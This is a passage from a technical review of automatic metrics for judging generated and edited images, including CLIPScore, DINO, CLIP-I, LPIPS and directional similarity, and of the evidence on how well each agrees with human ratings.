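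A variant, RefCLIPScore, also uses reference captions that people have written for the same image. It is the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the highest cosine between the candidate caption and any reference. With a CLIPScore of 0.75 and a best reference cosine of 0.80, it is 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 / 1.55, or about 0.77. It suits captioning tests, which often have several human captions per photograph, better than text-to-image tests, which usually have only the prompt.

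Papers use the name "CLIP score" for several numbers. *RePrompt* (2023) defines it as the plain cosine. The values near 30 that Lei and colleagues report for six generators look like cosines multiplied by 100. An image with a cosine of 0.30 could appear in print as 0.30, as 30, or as 0.75 if the cosine is multiplied by 2.5. Rescaling does not affect which generator scores highest, but changing the encoder can. Radford and colleagues alone trained eight versions of CLIP. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same encoder, scaling, prompts and added words, if any.

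### The original evidence

Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to judge captions. They compared it with older metrics, which measure how closely a caption resembles human-written references. These are the Kendall correlations with people's judgements:

| Dataset | What people did | CLIPScore | Best earlier metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K-Expert | Graded captions from 1 to 4 | 0.512 | 0.501 |
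| Flickr8K-CF | Said whether a caption was right | 0.344 | 0.295 |
| Composite | Rated captions on a scale | 0.538 | 0.524 |

CLIPScore did slightly better than metrics that used four or five human captions. The researchers also tested it on 250 of their own unpublished photographs, to rule out that CLIP had memorised the test images. On these, CLIPScore picked the majority's preferred caption 86% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 93% of the time.

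On another dataset, Pascal-50S, CLIPScore's accuracy depended heavily on which kinds of captions were compared. When one caption belonged to a different image, CLIPScore picked the right one 99.3% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 70.4% for two machine-written captions of the same image and 56.5% for two correct human captions. On news photographs, where a good caption often names people or events that viewers cannot identify from the picture alone, it agreed with people 65% of the time. METEOR, an older metric based on word overlap, reached 93% there.

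This is good evidence that CLIP can judge literal captions of everyday photographs, but judging a generator is a different task. The test images were mostly real photographs, with some clip art, so none had the typical defects of generated pictures. The pairwise tests also compared different captions for the same image, whereas a judge of generators compares several images for the same prompt, which CLIP does less well.

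### Word order and attribute binding

For *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), four experts wrote 400 pairs of captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", and found a photograph for each caption. A model passes the text test if it picks the right caption for both photographs, and the image test if it picks the right photograph for both captions. A pair counts toward the group score only if the model passes both tests.

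| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

CLIP can do worse than guessing on the image test because it fails whenever one photograph has a slightly higher cosine similarity with both captions, which makes it pick that photograph both times. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time, so CLIP's pass rate of 10.5% suggests that its choice often depends on the photograph and hardly at all on the caption. A judge that chose this way would still be right on half of ordinary image pairs, the same as chance.

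Winoground is small, and some of its items test more than word order. One caption, "it starts with Z and ends with A", describes a picture of a zebra. On items that depend on such indirect readings, people's group score was only 41%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore built a larger and simpler test with over 50,000 cases. In one part, the model sees a picture of, for example, a crouching cat near an open door, and has to reject a caption that swaps the two adjectives. CLIP was right 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. In another part, it had to pick the original caption from five versions with different word orders. It did so for 46% of captions from the COCO dataset, where guessing gives 20%.

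CLIP is therefore somewhat sensitive to word order, but its score depends mostly on whether the image matches the individual words in the prompt, a weakness usually called "bag of words". If a user asks for a red cube on a blue sphere and gets a blue cube on a red sphere, the CLIPScore will probably be about as high as for a correct image, because the image contains everything the prompt mentions.

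### Captions that share most of their words

Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, tested CLIPScore on mistakes that a model might really make. They took questions about photographs that an AI model had answered wrongly and turned both the wrong answer and the correct one into captions, so the two captions in each pair differ mainly in the answer. CLIPScore failed to rank the correct caption higher in 46.3% of 38,383 pairs. The majority of five people chose the wrong caption in 15.4% of a sample of 2,000 pairs.

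Some of these failures are probably due to errors in the data. Human checkers judged about one in eight of the generated captions faulty, and in a sample of 100 supposedly wrong answers, 10 were right. These errors may explain much of the human error rate, but they cannot explain why a metric does only slightly better than chance.

The result seems to conflict with an experiment by Hessel and colleagues, in which CLIPScore detected 87% of captions where one noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The type of mistake probably explains the difference. These are Ahmadi and Agrawal's average scores by type of question, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

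| Question | Correct captions | Incorrect captions |
|---|---|---|
| What sport | 0.584 | 0.480 |
| What animal | 0.544 | 0.436 |
| What colour | 0.466 | 0.454 |
| How many | 0.468 | 0.475 |
| What time | 0.405 | 0.469 |

The correct and incorrect captions here describe different photographs, so small differences in score mean little. Still, the score drops a lot when a caption names the wrong animal or sport, but not when it gives the wrong number or time.

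A nonsensical caption can score higher than a correct one if it names an object in the image. For a photograph of a giraffe on brown grass, "The color of the grass is brown" scored 0.405 and "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.736. Over nearly 24,000 such sets, captions with an irrelevant object from the image averaged 0.526 and correct captions averaged 0.501. Captions that listed three objects also scored higher than those that listed one (0.561 against 0.449), even when the words of the longer caption were shuffled (0.540). This is another reason not to compare average scores across prompt sets, because prompts that name more objects may score higher whichever generator made the images.

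### Counting, position and negation

*SVG-Score* (2026) tests for these mistakes on vector drawings. CLIPScore barely changed when the researchers kept each drawing but added one to every number in its caption, or replaced spatial terms with their opposites. Changing the colours in the caption had a slightly larger effect. Replacing the drawing with a few coloured circles or a plain background lowered the score much more.

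CLIP probably misses wrong numbers for the same reason it misses swapped colours. Training will rarely require it to distinguish a caption about three dogs from one about four dogs in the same setting. On spatial relations in photographs, such as "the dog is behind the tree", Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that CLIP chose the correct caption 56% of the time.

CLIP similarity also handles negation poorly, because naming an unwanted object, as in "a street with no cars", brings the text closer to images that contain it. Ahmadi and Agrawal compared 80,530 correct captions with versions that meant the opposite, and CLIPScore ranked the false version higher 41.4% of the time. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, 2025) built a test with 79,000 examples covering images, video and medical scans, on which current models often performed at chance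 level.

CLIP handles negation poorly partly because people seldom describe what is missing from a picture. According to *Not Just What's There* (2026), at most 0.7% of captions in the training data contain a negation. Several teams have retrained CLIP on captions with added negations. This improves results on similar test data but can make CLIP worse at things it already does well. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) describes negation as still unresolved, and attributes the problem to the way models compare images with text as well as the shortage of examples.

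### Writing in the image and long prompts

Many images on the internet contain writing, and their captions often repeat it. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) reports that CLIP learns from these captions to match the words in a caption with the letters in the image. Because of this bias, a poster with the words "golden retriever" on it could score well for a prompt that asked for the dog. CLIP is still not a reliable judge of lettering, since a rough match of words is little evidence of correct spelling or layout.

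CLIP cannot process all of a long prompt. Its text network accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), including start and end markers, which is roughly 60 English words. Evaluation software commonly cuts off the rest, so if a prompt asks for a red umbrella in its eightieth word, leaving the umbrella out of the image does not lower the score.

Researchers have largely solved this part of the problem. *Long-CLIP* (2024) extends the limit to 248 tokens. CLIP stores a separate embedding for each position in the text. According to *β-CLIP* (2025), Long-CLIP keeps the first 20 positions unchanged and stretches the other 57 by a factor of four, which makes 20 + 228 = 248. TULIP replaces the fixed positions with relative ones and can accept text of any length. *β-CLIP* also cites a finding that training on long captions makes models worse at matching short ones, though a later method recovers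 some of the loss. Even if the umbrella is now within the limit, it still has to affect a single embedding that summarises the whole prompt.

### Visual defects and harmless changes

CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its text, not perceptual quality. *RePrompt* uses it to assess "image quality" but explains that the term means semantic match with the text. Defects have little effect on the score, likely for two reasons. Captions on the internet rarely mention that a hand has five fingers, so training on them did little to teach CLIP to check. The usual version of CLIP also shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so a finger 20 pixels wide in a picture 1,024 pixels wide becomes about 4 pixels wide.

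In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested CLIPScore and four other metrics on photographs with one main object and simple captions such as "There is a dog." Blurring the photograph changed the scores much less than moving the object to another part of the picture. They did not test defects such as extra fingers or melted faces.

They mainly tested whether the scores stay the same when a photograph is changed without altering its meaning. In 96.6% of 480 pairs, most raters considered the original and the changed version equally good. But turning the photograph upside down raised the metrics' scores by 6–8%, moving the object from the top left to the bottom right raised them by 7–9%, and rotating the photograph by ten degrees changed them by 4–6%. Objects that filled 50–70% of the area scored highest, so a generator that tends to produce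 close-ups may have an advantage over one that produces wide views.

CLIPScore gives upside-down pictures a slightly higher score, which is a bigger problem for judging generators than for judging captions. "There is a dog" is still true of an upside-down dog, so a caption metric should give it the same score as an upright one. But someone who asked a generator for a dog would usually want the picture the right way up, so an upside-down one should score lower.

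The caption's wording also affected the score. Adding "African" to the caption of an ordinary object such as a bed lowered CLIPScore by about 7%, while "American" or "European" raised it by about 1%. "Expensive" lowered it by 6.2% and "cheap" raised it by 2%. Agarwal and colleagues found that words with more negative associations in CLIP's embeddings tended to reduce the score more. A penalty for any adjective that the picture can't confirm would instead lower the score equally for all such adjectives.

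They also estimated how often such changes would reverse a comparison between two captioning systems whose average scores differ by 0.7%. For CLIPScore, moving the object reversed the order in about 36% of cases, turning the picture upside down in 28%, and changing a cultural adjective in 16%. These figures are for single images. Averaging over many images would reduce the problem, except for a generator whose usual style of composition consistently raises its scores. On the photographic prompts that Lei and colleagues used, the highest CLIPScore among the six generators was only 8% above the lowest, a difference about as large as the effect of moving an object across the picture.

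Agarwal and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts each image's measured sensitivity from its score. This roughly halves the unwanted variation without reducing agreement with people's choices between captions. The correction only works for changes that someone has tested.

### What newer encoders have fixed

Yuksekgonul and colleagues retrained CLIP with word-swapped captions and similar images in each batch, so that matching images to captions would require attention to word order. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations, up from CLIP's 63%, and 71% on attributes, up from 62%. Later papers report gains without swapped captions. One of them, *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), also warns that models can do well on SugarCrepe, a popular test, by exploiting its flaws. Gains are often small on tests that differ from the training data. In *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning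 in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025), the retrained model averages 43.9 on a test called CREPE, compared with 41.0 for the original CLIP. Its score for negation rises only from 47.8 to 48.1.

CLIP is also poor at comparing two images. *Finetuning CLIP to Reason about Pairwise Differences* (Sam, Willmott and colleagues, 2024) tested this by subtracting one image's embedding from another's and checking whether the result matched a description of the difference, such as which animal is larger. CLIP was right 52–55% of the time. Training it on descriptions of differences raised this to 59–68%, which is still far from reliable.

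Newer encoders such as Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder are better than CLIP at recognising images and finding matching text. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can also detect swapped details, using computer-made scenes of simple objects in which, for example, two objects had exchanged colours. As in Winoground, a model had to pick the right caption for each of two images and the right image for each caption, so guessing would succeed 16.7% of the time.

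The researchers also tried using the same encoders differently, without retraining them. They split the caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog", cut the image into many overlapping pieces, found the piece most similar to each phrase, and averaged those similarities.

| Encoder and method | Colour | Material | Size | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one cosine | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 3.3% |
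| Largest SigLIP 2, one cosine | 6.0% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| CLIP, phrase by phrase | 76.5% | 15.7% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Largest SigLIP 2, phrase by phrase | 96.2% | 91.7% | 18.1% | 19.7% |

A newer encoder barely helps when the score is still the usual single cosine between image and text. Matching phrase by phrase nearly solves colour and material but leaves size and quantity close to chance. The encoders must therefore already capture colour and material, and the single comparison loses them. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) also locates the problem in the comparison between image and text. Phrase-by-phrase matching is slower, and natural prompts would be harder to split than these simple captions.

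*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) is a more recent test that uses realistic scenes. Delisle and Perona argue that earlier benchmarks were too easy because their paired images differed in almost every pixel, so a model could match them by the background or layout. CompoSET has 1,776 pairs of AI-generated scenes that differ by a single controlled edit, such as a tin changing from red to blue. The edits alter only 8% of the pixels on average and cover 16 types, including colour, count, position and pose. All 22 encoders tested, which use the same two-network design as CLIP, scored at or below chance.

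This test is stricter than most comparisons of generators, where the two images differ in many ways. But those other differences would not help a judge that misses the one detail the prompt specified. They would add variation of the kind Agarwal and colleagues measured, which could easily outweigh any small effect of the detail. So when the score is a single cosine, newer encoders have not solved the problems with attribute binding, counting or spatial relations. Retraining has reduced the problem with negation on some tests, but only the limit on prompt length has a fairly complete fix. None of these studies measured whether newer encoders are better at noticing visual defects or less easily misled by text in the image.

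### When a coarse check is enough

Some uses of CLIPScore do not require it to detect fine details. *ProTIP* (2024) measures how often small typing errors in a prompt, such as "daog" for "dog", cause a generator to produce something else. It needs to score many images automatically, and it defends CLIPScore as imperfect but generally consistent with human judgement. Its method also allows users to replace CLIPScore with a better measure. CLIPScore should detect the change if a typo makes the dog disappear from the picture, but it may well miss a change in the colour of the dog's ball from red to blue.

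CLIPScore is useful for finding blank or unrelated images in a large collection, or for checking that a generator in training has started drawing the right subjects. Its 99.3% accuracy on captions from the wrong image and the large drops in *SVG-Score* support this use. It is much less useful for choosing between two good generators, because both will usually draw the right subject and differ in details that CLIPScore misses.

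## Image-image similarity for edited and personalised images

Researchers measure the similarity between two images to check whether an edit left the rest of a photograph unchanged, or whether a personalised image shows the user's own dog. CLIPScore cannot check either, because it compares an image with a text. The result of an image-image comparison depends on the similarity measure and on which two images researchers compare.

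### From pixels to embeddings

| Measure | What it compares | Score for identical images |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The colour values of matching pixels | 0 |
| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and structure in small matching patches | 1 |
| LPIPS | Features that a neural network detects at matching places | 0 |
| CLIP-I | CLIP's embeddings of the two whole images | 1 |
| DINO score | DINO's embeddings of the two whole images | 1 |

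L1 is the average absolute difference between corresponding pixels in two images. It is very sensitive to position, so shifting a detailed picture sideways by a few pixels can raise it a lot, though a viewer would hardly notice.

SSIM, short for structural similarity, compares a patch x in one image with the matching patch y in the other:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)).

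Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance of the two patches. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. The image's score is the average over all patches. According to the survey *Image Editing with Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers use SSIM for tasks where the generator has to follow a sketch or an edge map.

LPIPS is a distance, so a lower score means the images are more similar. It runs both images through an image-recognition network and adds up the weighted squared differences between their features. Its developers fitted the weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original.

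CLIP-I and the DINO score each measure the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two images. Editing studies compare the result either with the source or with a reference edit made beforehand, as *InstructBrush* (2024) does with SSIM and LPIPS. Personalisation studies compare generated images with real photographs of the subject and average over the pairs. In editing, a high CLIP-I means that little has changed if the comparison is with the source, or that the result is close to the expected one if it is with a reference edit. Papers often use the same name for both, so readers have to check which images were compared.

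### Telling two yellow clocks apart

In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced a method that fine-tunes a generator on three to five photographs of a subject, such as a particular backpack or dog. They tested it on 30 subjects with 25 prompts each, generating four images per prompt, or 3,000 in all.

Ruiz and colleagues objected to CLIP-I because CLIP learns from captions. Two different yellow clocks may have nearly the same caption, so CLIP's training does little to separate their embeddings. DINO learns from images without captions. They describe its training as learning to tell images apart even after random alterations such as cropping. DINO should therefore retain details that a caption would leave out, such as an oversized number three on a clock face.

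| Images compared with photographs of the subject | DINO | CLIP-I |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.774 | 0.885 |
| DreamBooth with Imagen | 0.696 | 0.812 |
| DreamBooth with Stable Diffusion | 0.668 | 0.803 |
| Textual Inversion with Stable Diffusion | 0.569 | 0.780 |

People who compared the two Stable Diffusion methods preferred DreamBooth's version of the subject 68% of the time and Textual Inversion's 22%. The methods' DINO scores differ by 0.099 and their CLIP-I scores by only 0.023, but that alone doesn't make DINO the better judge, since its scores may be more spread out. The correlation with people's preferences is more direct evidence, and it was 0.32 for DINO and 0.27 for CLIP-I. DINO's advantage is small, and its scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in preferences. It nevertheless became the standard choice, and *ShadowPEFT* (2026) still treats it as the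 primary measure of subject fidelity.

### When the highest score means copying

Both measures compare whole images, including the background and the subject's pose. Even real photographs of the same subject have a DINO similarity of only 0.774. A generator can therefore raise its score by reproducing the reference photographs too closely.

Ruiz and colleagues' own experiments show signs of this. When they added a training step to stop the generator from copying the poses and surroundings in the few photographs it had learned from, the images became more varied but the DINO score fell from 0.712 to 0.684. *InstructBooth* (2023) reports the same problem in images of a teddy bear playing tennis, where a three-legged bear in the original pose scored higher than a more faithful bear in a new pose. The researchers chose those images to make the point and were promoting their own method, so the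 examples show that the failure can happen but not how often.

A newer method, IP-Adapter-Plus, has a DINO score of 0.846 on the same test set, well above the score for real photographs. The two figures come from different papers, which may not have averaged over the same photographs. Still, if a generated image of a dog is closer to the reference than another photograph of that dog is, the method has probably copied other parts of the reference as well as the dog.

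*BLIP-Diffusion* (2023) recommends reading DINO and CLIP-I together with CLIP-T, the cosine similarity between the image and prompt embeddings. A generator that copies its training photographs gets high DINO and CLIP-I scores but a low CLIP-T, while one that has never seen the subject can get the opposite.

### An edit that does nothing

The same weakness is worse in editing. In the red car example, suppose the editor returns the street photograph unchanged. The source and the result have the same embedding v, so

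CLIP-I = v · v / (|v| |v|) = 1.

An editor that returns the input image unchanged gets the best possible score on every measure, with a DINO score and SSIM of 1 and an L1 and LPIPS of 0.

A correct edit always has a worse L1 score than an unchanged copy of the input, and the score worsens as the user asks for larger changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an edit changes the pixels of a car covering 5% of the picture by 0.4 on average, L1 is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. If the user instead asks for a snowy night and 90% of the pixels change by 0.3, L1 is 0.27, more than 13 times as high, though both edits are correct. Wrongly painting over a window that covers 0.5% of the picture might add only 0.002.

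### Measuring the direction of a change

Directional similarity tests whether an image changed in the way the text asked. *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) developed it to train generators, for example to turn a generator of dog pictures into a generator of cat pictures without showing it any cats. Training the generator simply to increase the CLIP similarity between its pictures and the word "cat" led to tiny pixel changes that raised the score without producing a convincing cat. It also did not encourage the generator to produce varied pictures.

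The researchers instead compared two changes:

1. Subtract the embedding of the old text from that of the new one: ΔT = E(cat) − E(dog).
2. Subtract the embedding of the old image from that of the new one: ΔI = E(new image) − E(old image).
3. Take the cosine of the angle between them: directional similarity = ΔI · ΔT / (|ΔI| |ΔT|).

Training then reduces 1 minus this value. A generator that always draws the same cat now gets a high loss, because the changes from many different dogs to one cat point in different directions and cannot all match ΔT. Pixel changes that raise the similarity without making the intended edit are also harder to find, because they have to work for every starting image.

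Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) applied the measure to editing in *InstructPix2Pix*. For the instruction "have her ride a dragon", one caption might describe a girl on a horse and the other the same girl on a dragon. What the captions share tends to cancel out in ΔT, leaving roughly the change from horse to dragon.

For the red car, suppose that ΔT is (1, 0) in a simplified embedding with two numbers. An edit that changes only the car might give ΔI = (0.1, 0), which has a directional similarity of 1. If the edit also alters the house, ΔI might be (0.1, 0.1), which lowers the score to 0.71. But an edit that gives the car a barely visible blue tint, with ΔI = (0.01, 0), also scores 1, because cosine similarity ignores the size of the change. For an unchanged photograph, ΔI is zero and the score is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

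Directional similarity also needs a caption for each image, but many editing datasets contain only instructions. *Instruct-CLIP* (2025) trains a model to compare the change in the image with the instruction itself. For this part of its evaluation, *InstructBrush* compares the change with the change between a pair of example images, so it needs no text.

### Why one number was not enough

Brooks and colleagues compared their editor with the older SDEdit on two measures, CLIP similarity to the source image and directional similarity. A stronger edit usually raises directional similarity, because it matches the requested change better, but lowers similarity to the source. Both editors have a setting for edit strength, so a single score for each would partly reflect the setting used.

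"InstructPix2Pix: Learning to Follow Image Editing Instructions" runs each editor at many strengths and plots directional similarity against similarity to the source image. Suppose editor A scores 0.10 on directional similarity and 0.90 on similarity to the source, while editor B scores 0.20 and 0.80. These scores don't show which editor is better. If B's strength is then lowered until its directional similarity is also 0.10, and its similarity to the source is 0.93, B is better at that level of directional similarity. In the paper's comparison, InstructPix2Pix had notably higher similarity to the source than SDEdit at the same directional similarity.

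The comparison may have favoured InstructPix2Pix somewhat, because Brooks and colleagues had also used directional similarity to select its training images. A curve also doesn't show which point users would like best. Brooks and colleagues found it useful to adjust the settings for each image in their own examples. *FlowSlider* (2026), which presents an editor with adjustable strength, still uses a similar pair of measures: directional similarity and DreamSim, a learned measure of distance from the source image.

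### Too little editing and too much

In *Preserve or Modify?*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2024) tested whether each measure scored a good edit above two alternatives, a source image with only a negligible alteration and a completely new image generated from the target text. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time. They used 100 cases from TEdBench and 1,053 from MagicBrush, a set of mostly small local edits.

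| Measure | TEdBench | MagicBrush |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| DINO score | 28.0% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-I | 28.1% | 81.0% |
| CLIP-T | 31.2% | 26.0% |
| Directional similarity | 35.0% | 60.1% |
| AugCLIP | 57.0% | 88.9% |

As the blue car example would predict, LPIPS and DINO failed on MagicBrush because the nearly unchanged image was almost always closest to the source. CLIP-I should have failed for the same reason, so its 81% is surprising. The "negligible" alteration may have changed the image's CLIP embedding more than the small edits did, much as a slight rotation changed CLIPScore in Agarwal and colleagues' tests.

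Directional similarity mostly failed in the opposite way, by scoring the completely new picture above the good edit in 63% of the TEdBench cases and 35.1% of the MagicBrush cases. On the EditVal test, it also ranked DiffEdit first and Prompt-to-Prompt last among three editing methods, the exact reverse of the human ranking.

Averaging a preservation score with CLIP-T did not solve the problem, and often agreed with people less well than one of the scores alone. Kim and colleagues argue that the right balance depends on the request. Their own measure, AugCLIP, estimates where the embedding of an ideal edit would lie. GPT-4V, a predecessor of GPT-4o, lists visual features of the source and of the target. A simple classifier then finds a boundary w · x + b = 0 between the two lists in CLIP's embedding space. AugCLIP moves the source embedding s straight to that boundary by adding

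v = −((w · s + b) / |w|²) w,

and scores the edit by its cosine similarity with s + v. This is the smallest change that brings the source to the point of counting as the target. AugCLIP did best on TEdBench, but still failed in 43% of cases. Generating the descriptions takes about 12 seconds, so it also loses much of the speed that makes CLIP measures attractive.

### One reference for many possible answers

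Comparing the result with a finished edit seems to avoid the problem of high scores for an unchanged source. *MagicBrush* (Zhang, Mo and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset for this, with 10,388 edits to real photographs. For each edit, a crowd worker wrote an instruction, marked the area to change and tried different prompts in OpenAI's DALL-E 2 until they got a result they liked, which became the reference. L1, CLIP-I and DINO then measure how close other editing models come to that reference.

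However, most instructions have many good answers. If the instruction is "put a hat on the dog" and the reference shows a straw hat, an equally good edit with a woollen hat is further from the reference. DALL-E 2 adds another difficulty because it fills in the marked area without seeing what was there. *Leveraging LLMs for On-the-Fly Instruction Guided Image Editing* (2024) gives the example of an instruction to turn a teddy bear black. The reference contains a black bear of a different shape, so an editor that recolours the original bear, as the user probably wanted, loses marks for keeping its shape.

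*Hands-off Image Editing* (2025) argues that CLIP-T is fairer here, because the caption "a black teddy bear" fits any black teddy bear. Its editor scored higher than InstructPix2Pix on CLIP-T (0.290 against 0.276) but lower on CLIP-I (0.829 against 0.852), so its developers had a reason to prefer CLIP-T. The paper's objection to reference images still holds, but CLIP-T has the weaknesses of any single comparison between image and text, and it ignores the source image.

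References also fail to solve the original problem when the edits are small. Most of a MagicBrush reference is identical to the source, so an editor that changes almost nothing is already close to it. Zhang and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four edits in 100 cases, once for following the instruction and once for image quality:

| Editor | CLIP-I | DINO | Best at following | Best quality |
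|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | 0.949 | 0.921 | 16 | 15 |
| InstructPix2Pix, fine-tuned on MagicBrush | 0.933 | 0.899 | 51 | 49 |
| Text2LIVE | 0.924 | 0.881 | 0 | 9 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.852 | 0.743 | 33 | 27 |

Text2LIVE beat the original InstructPix2Pix on both automatic scores, but nobody chose it for following the instruction. In the ImagenHub study, it often returned its input unchanged. GLIDE received the marked area as an extra input and changed only that area, which helps explain its high similarity. Across the four editors, the rank correlation between CLIP-I and people's choices for following the instruction is zero, though four editors are too few for a firm conclusion.

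Fine-tuning InstructPix2Pix on MagicBrush raised its DINO score from 0.743 to 0.899. But when people directly compared single edits, they thought the fine-tuned version followed the instruction better in 40 cases and the original in 35, with 25 ties. They preferred the fine-tuned version's quality by a wider margin, 48 to 33. Some of the DINO gain probably came from the model learning to edit the way DALL-E 2 does.

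### DreamBench++ and its human ratings

*DreamBench++* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) evaluates personalised images using 150 reference images of animals, people, objects and artistic styles. Each reference image has nine prompts: four for realistic images, three for other styles and two for more imaginative scenes. Seven trained annotators scored the output of seven methods from 0 to 4, once for preserving the subject or style and once for following the prompt. At least two people rated each image. GPT-4o used the same scale and instructions.

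These are the average scores, with the human ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Method | Preservation, people | DINO | CLIP-I | Prompt, people | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter-Plus | 0.755 | 0.834 | 0.917 | 0.541 | 0.282 |
| DreamBooth LoRA | 0.571 | 0.628 | 0.784 | 0.821 | 0.341 |
| IP-Adapter | 0.570 | 0.667 | 0.855 | 0.688 | 0.309 |
| BLIP-Diffusion | 0.513 | 0.649 | 0.823 | 0.577 | 0.286 |
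| DreamBooth | 0.453 | 0.544 | 0.753 | 0.679 | 0.323 |
| Emu2 | 0.410 | 0.539 | 0.763 | 0.641 | 0.310 |
| Textual Inversion | 0.316 | 0.437 | 0.726 | 0.604 | 0.302 |

IP-Adapter-Plus came first for preservation and last for following the prompt, as expected, because it stays very close to the reference. Peng and colleagues rank the methods by the product of the two GPT-4o scores, which puts IP-Adapter-Plus fifth. First is DreamBooth LoRA, a lighter form of DreamBooth on a newer generator.

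The older measures rank whole methods fairly well. For preservation, Spearman's ρ with the human ranking, calculated from these averages, is 0.89 for DINO and 0.86 for CLIP-I, compared with 0.96 for GPT-4o. For prompt following, CLIP-T and GPT-4o put the seven methods in the same order, so both have a ρ of 0.89.

On single images, the differences are much larger. These are the correlations for preservation within each method's output:

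| Method | Two people | GPT-4o | DINO | CLIP-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter-Plus | 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.04 | 0.13 |
| DreamBooth LoRA | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| IP-Adapter | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| BLIP-Diffusion | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| DreamBooth | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Emu2 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Textual Inversion | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Peng and colleagues divide each automated judge's correlation with human ratings by the correlation between two human raters, then average the results. On preservation, GPT-4o reaches 83% of the agreement between humans, compared with 61% for CLIP-I and 51% for DINO. On following the prompt, GPT-4o reaches about 99% and CLIP-T 61%.

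DINO is nearly useless for judging images from the two IP-Adapter methods, even though people still agree with one another about those images. According to Peng and colleagues, DINO tends to give high scores for the right overall shape and little weight to texture and facial features. Once a generator usually gets the shape right, DINO misses most of the remaining differences. A developer could therefore still use DINO to check whether a new method preserves subjects better on average, but not to pick the best of several images from IP-Adapter.

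The study's comparison may favour GPT-4o, since the study proposes it as the judge. GPT-4o also had an advantage because it was given the same question as the raters, while DINO and CLIP-I only compare two images. Scores from newer graders such as GPT-5 have since matched human ratings of edits slightly better than GPT-4o's.

### LPIPS on ImagenHub, and the dispute over DINO

Ku and colleagues tested three of these measures in *VIEScore*, using the ImagenHub ratings. The table shows each measure's average rank correlation with people's overall scores.

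| Task | LPIPS | DINO | CLIP-I | GPT-4o | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing by text | 0.11 | – | – | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Editing inside a marked area | −0.07 | – | – | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Following a control image, such as an edge map | 0.41 | – | – | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| New image of a given subject | – | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Putting a given subject into an existing image | – | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
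| Combining several given subjects | – | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

LPIPS had almost no relation to people's ratings of edits, but did reasonably well when the generator had to follow a control image. Ku and colleagues attribute this to LPIPS being good at detecting distortions, which were common in that task and rarer in edits. If so, LPIPS would also become less useful as generators improve. Another likely reason is that a control image fixes the layout, so large differences from it are more often mistakes.

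DINO beats CLIP-I for single subjects here, as it did in the DreamBooth study, but loses to it in DreamBench++. Kim and colleagues found an even larger gap in CLIP-I's favour. On personalised images, CLIP-I matched people's choices 86% of the time and DINO only 29%, though the study asked fewer than 40 questions. The choice of generators may explain much of the conflict. In DreamBench++, the two measures are about equal on the older methods that fine-tune a generator for each subject, and CLIP-I's advantage comes mainly from BLIP-Diffusion and the IP-Adapters. DreamBench++ also includes faces and artistic styles, which were not among the 30 objects and pets in the DreamBooth study. The argument about yellow clocks is still sound, but it does not justify assuming that DINO is the better judge of newer generators.

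### Current editors

All of these tests used editors from 2023 or earlier, and more recent papers differ on the measures. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) calls directional similarity "arguably the most critical metric" for the task, and also describes a general move towards human-aligned and hybrid evaluation. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), a benchmark covering 29 editors, says that CLIP-I and DINO often miss fine details of an edit. It uses a multimodal model to score edits separately on following the instruction, consistency with the source and visual quality.

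Those scores suggest that the unchanged source is still a problem. On general edits, the open model FLUX.1 Kontext Dev averages 3.53 for following instructions and 2.98 for consistency. On visual puzzles, such as marking the best path through a diagram, it averages only 1.27 for following instructions, but its consistency rises to 3.98. It probably leaves much of the picture alone when it cannot solve the puzzle, so scoring by similarity to the source would rate its failed puzzles above its general edits.

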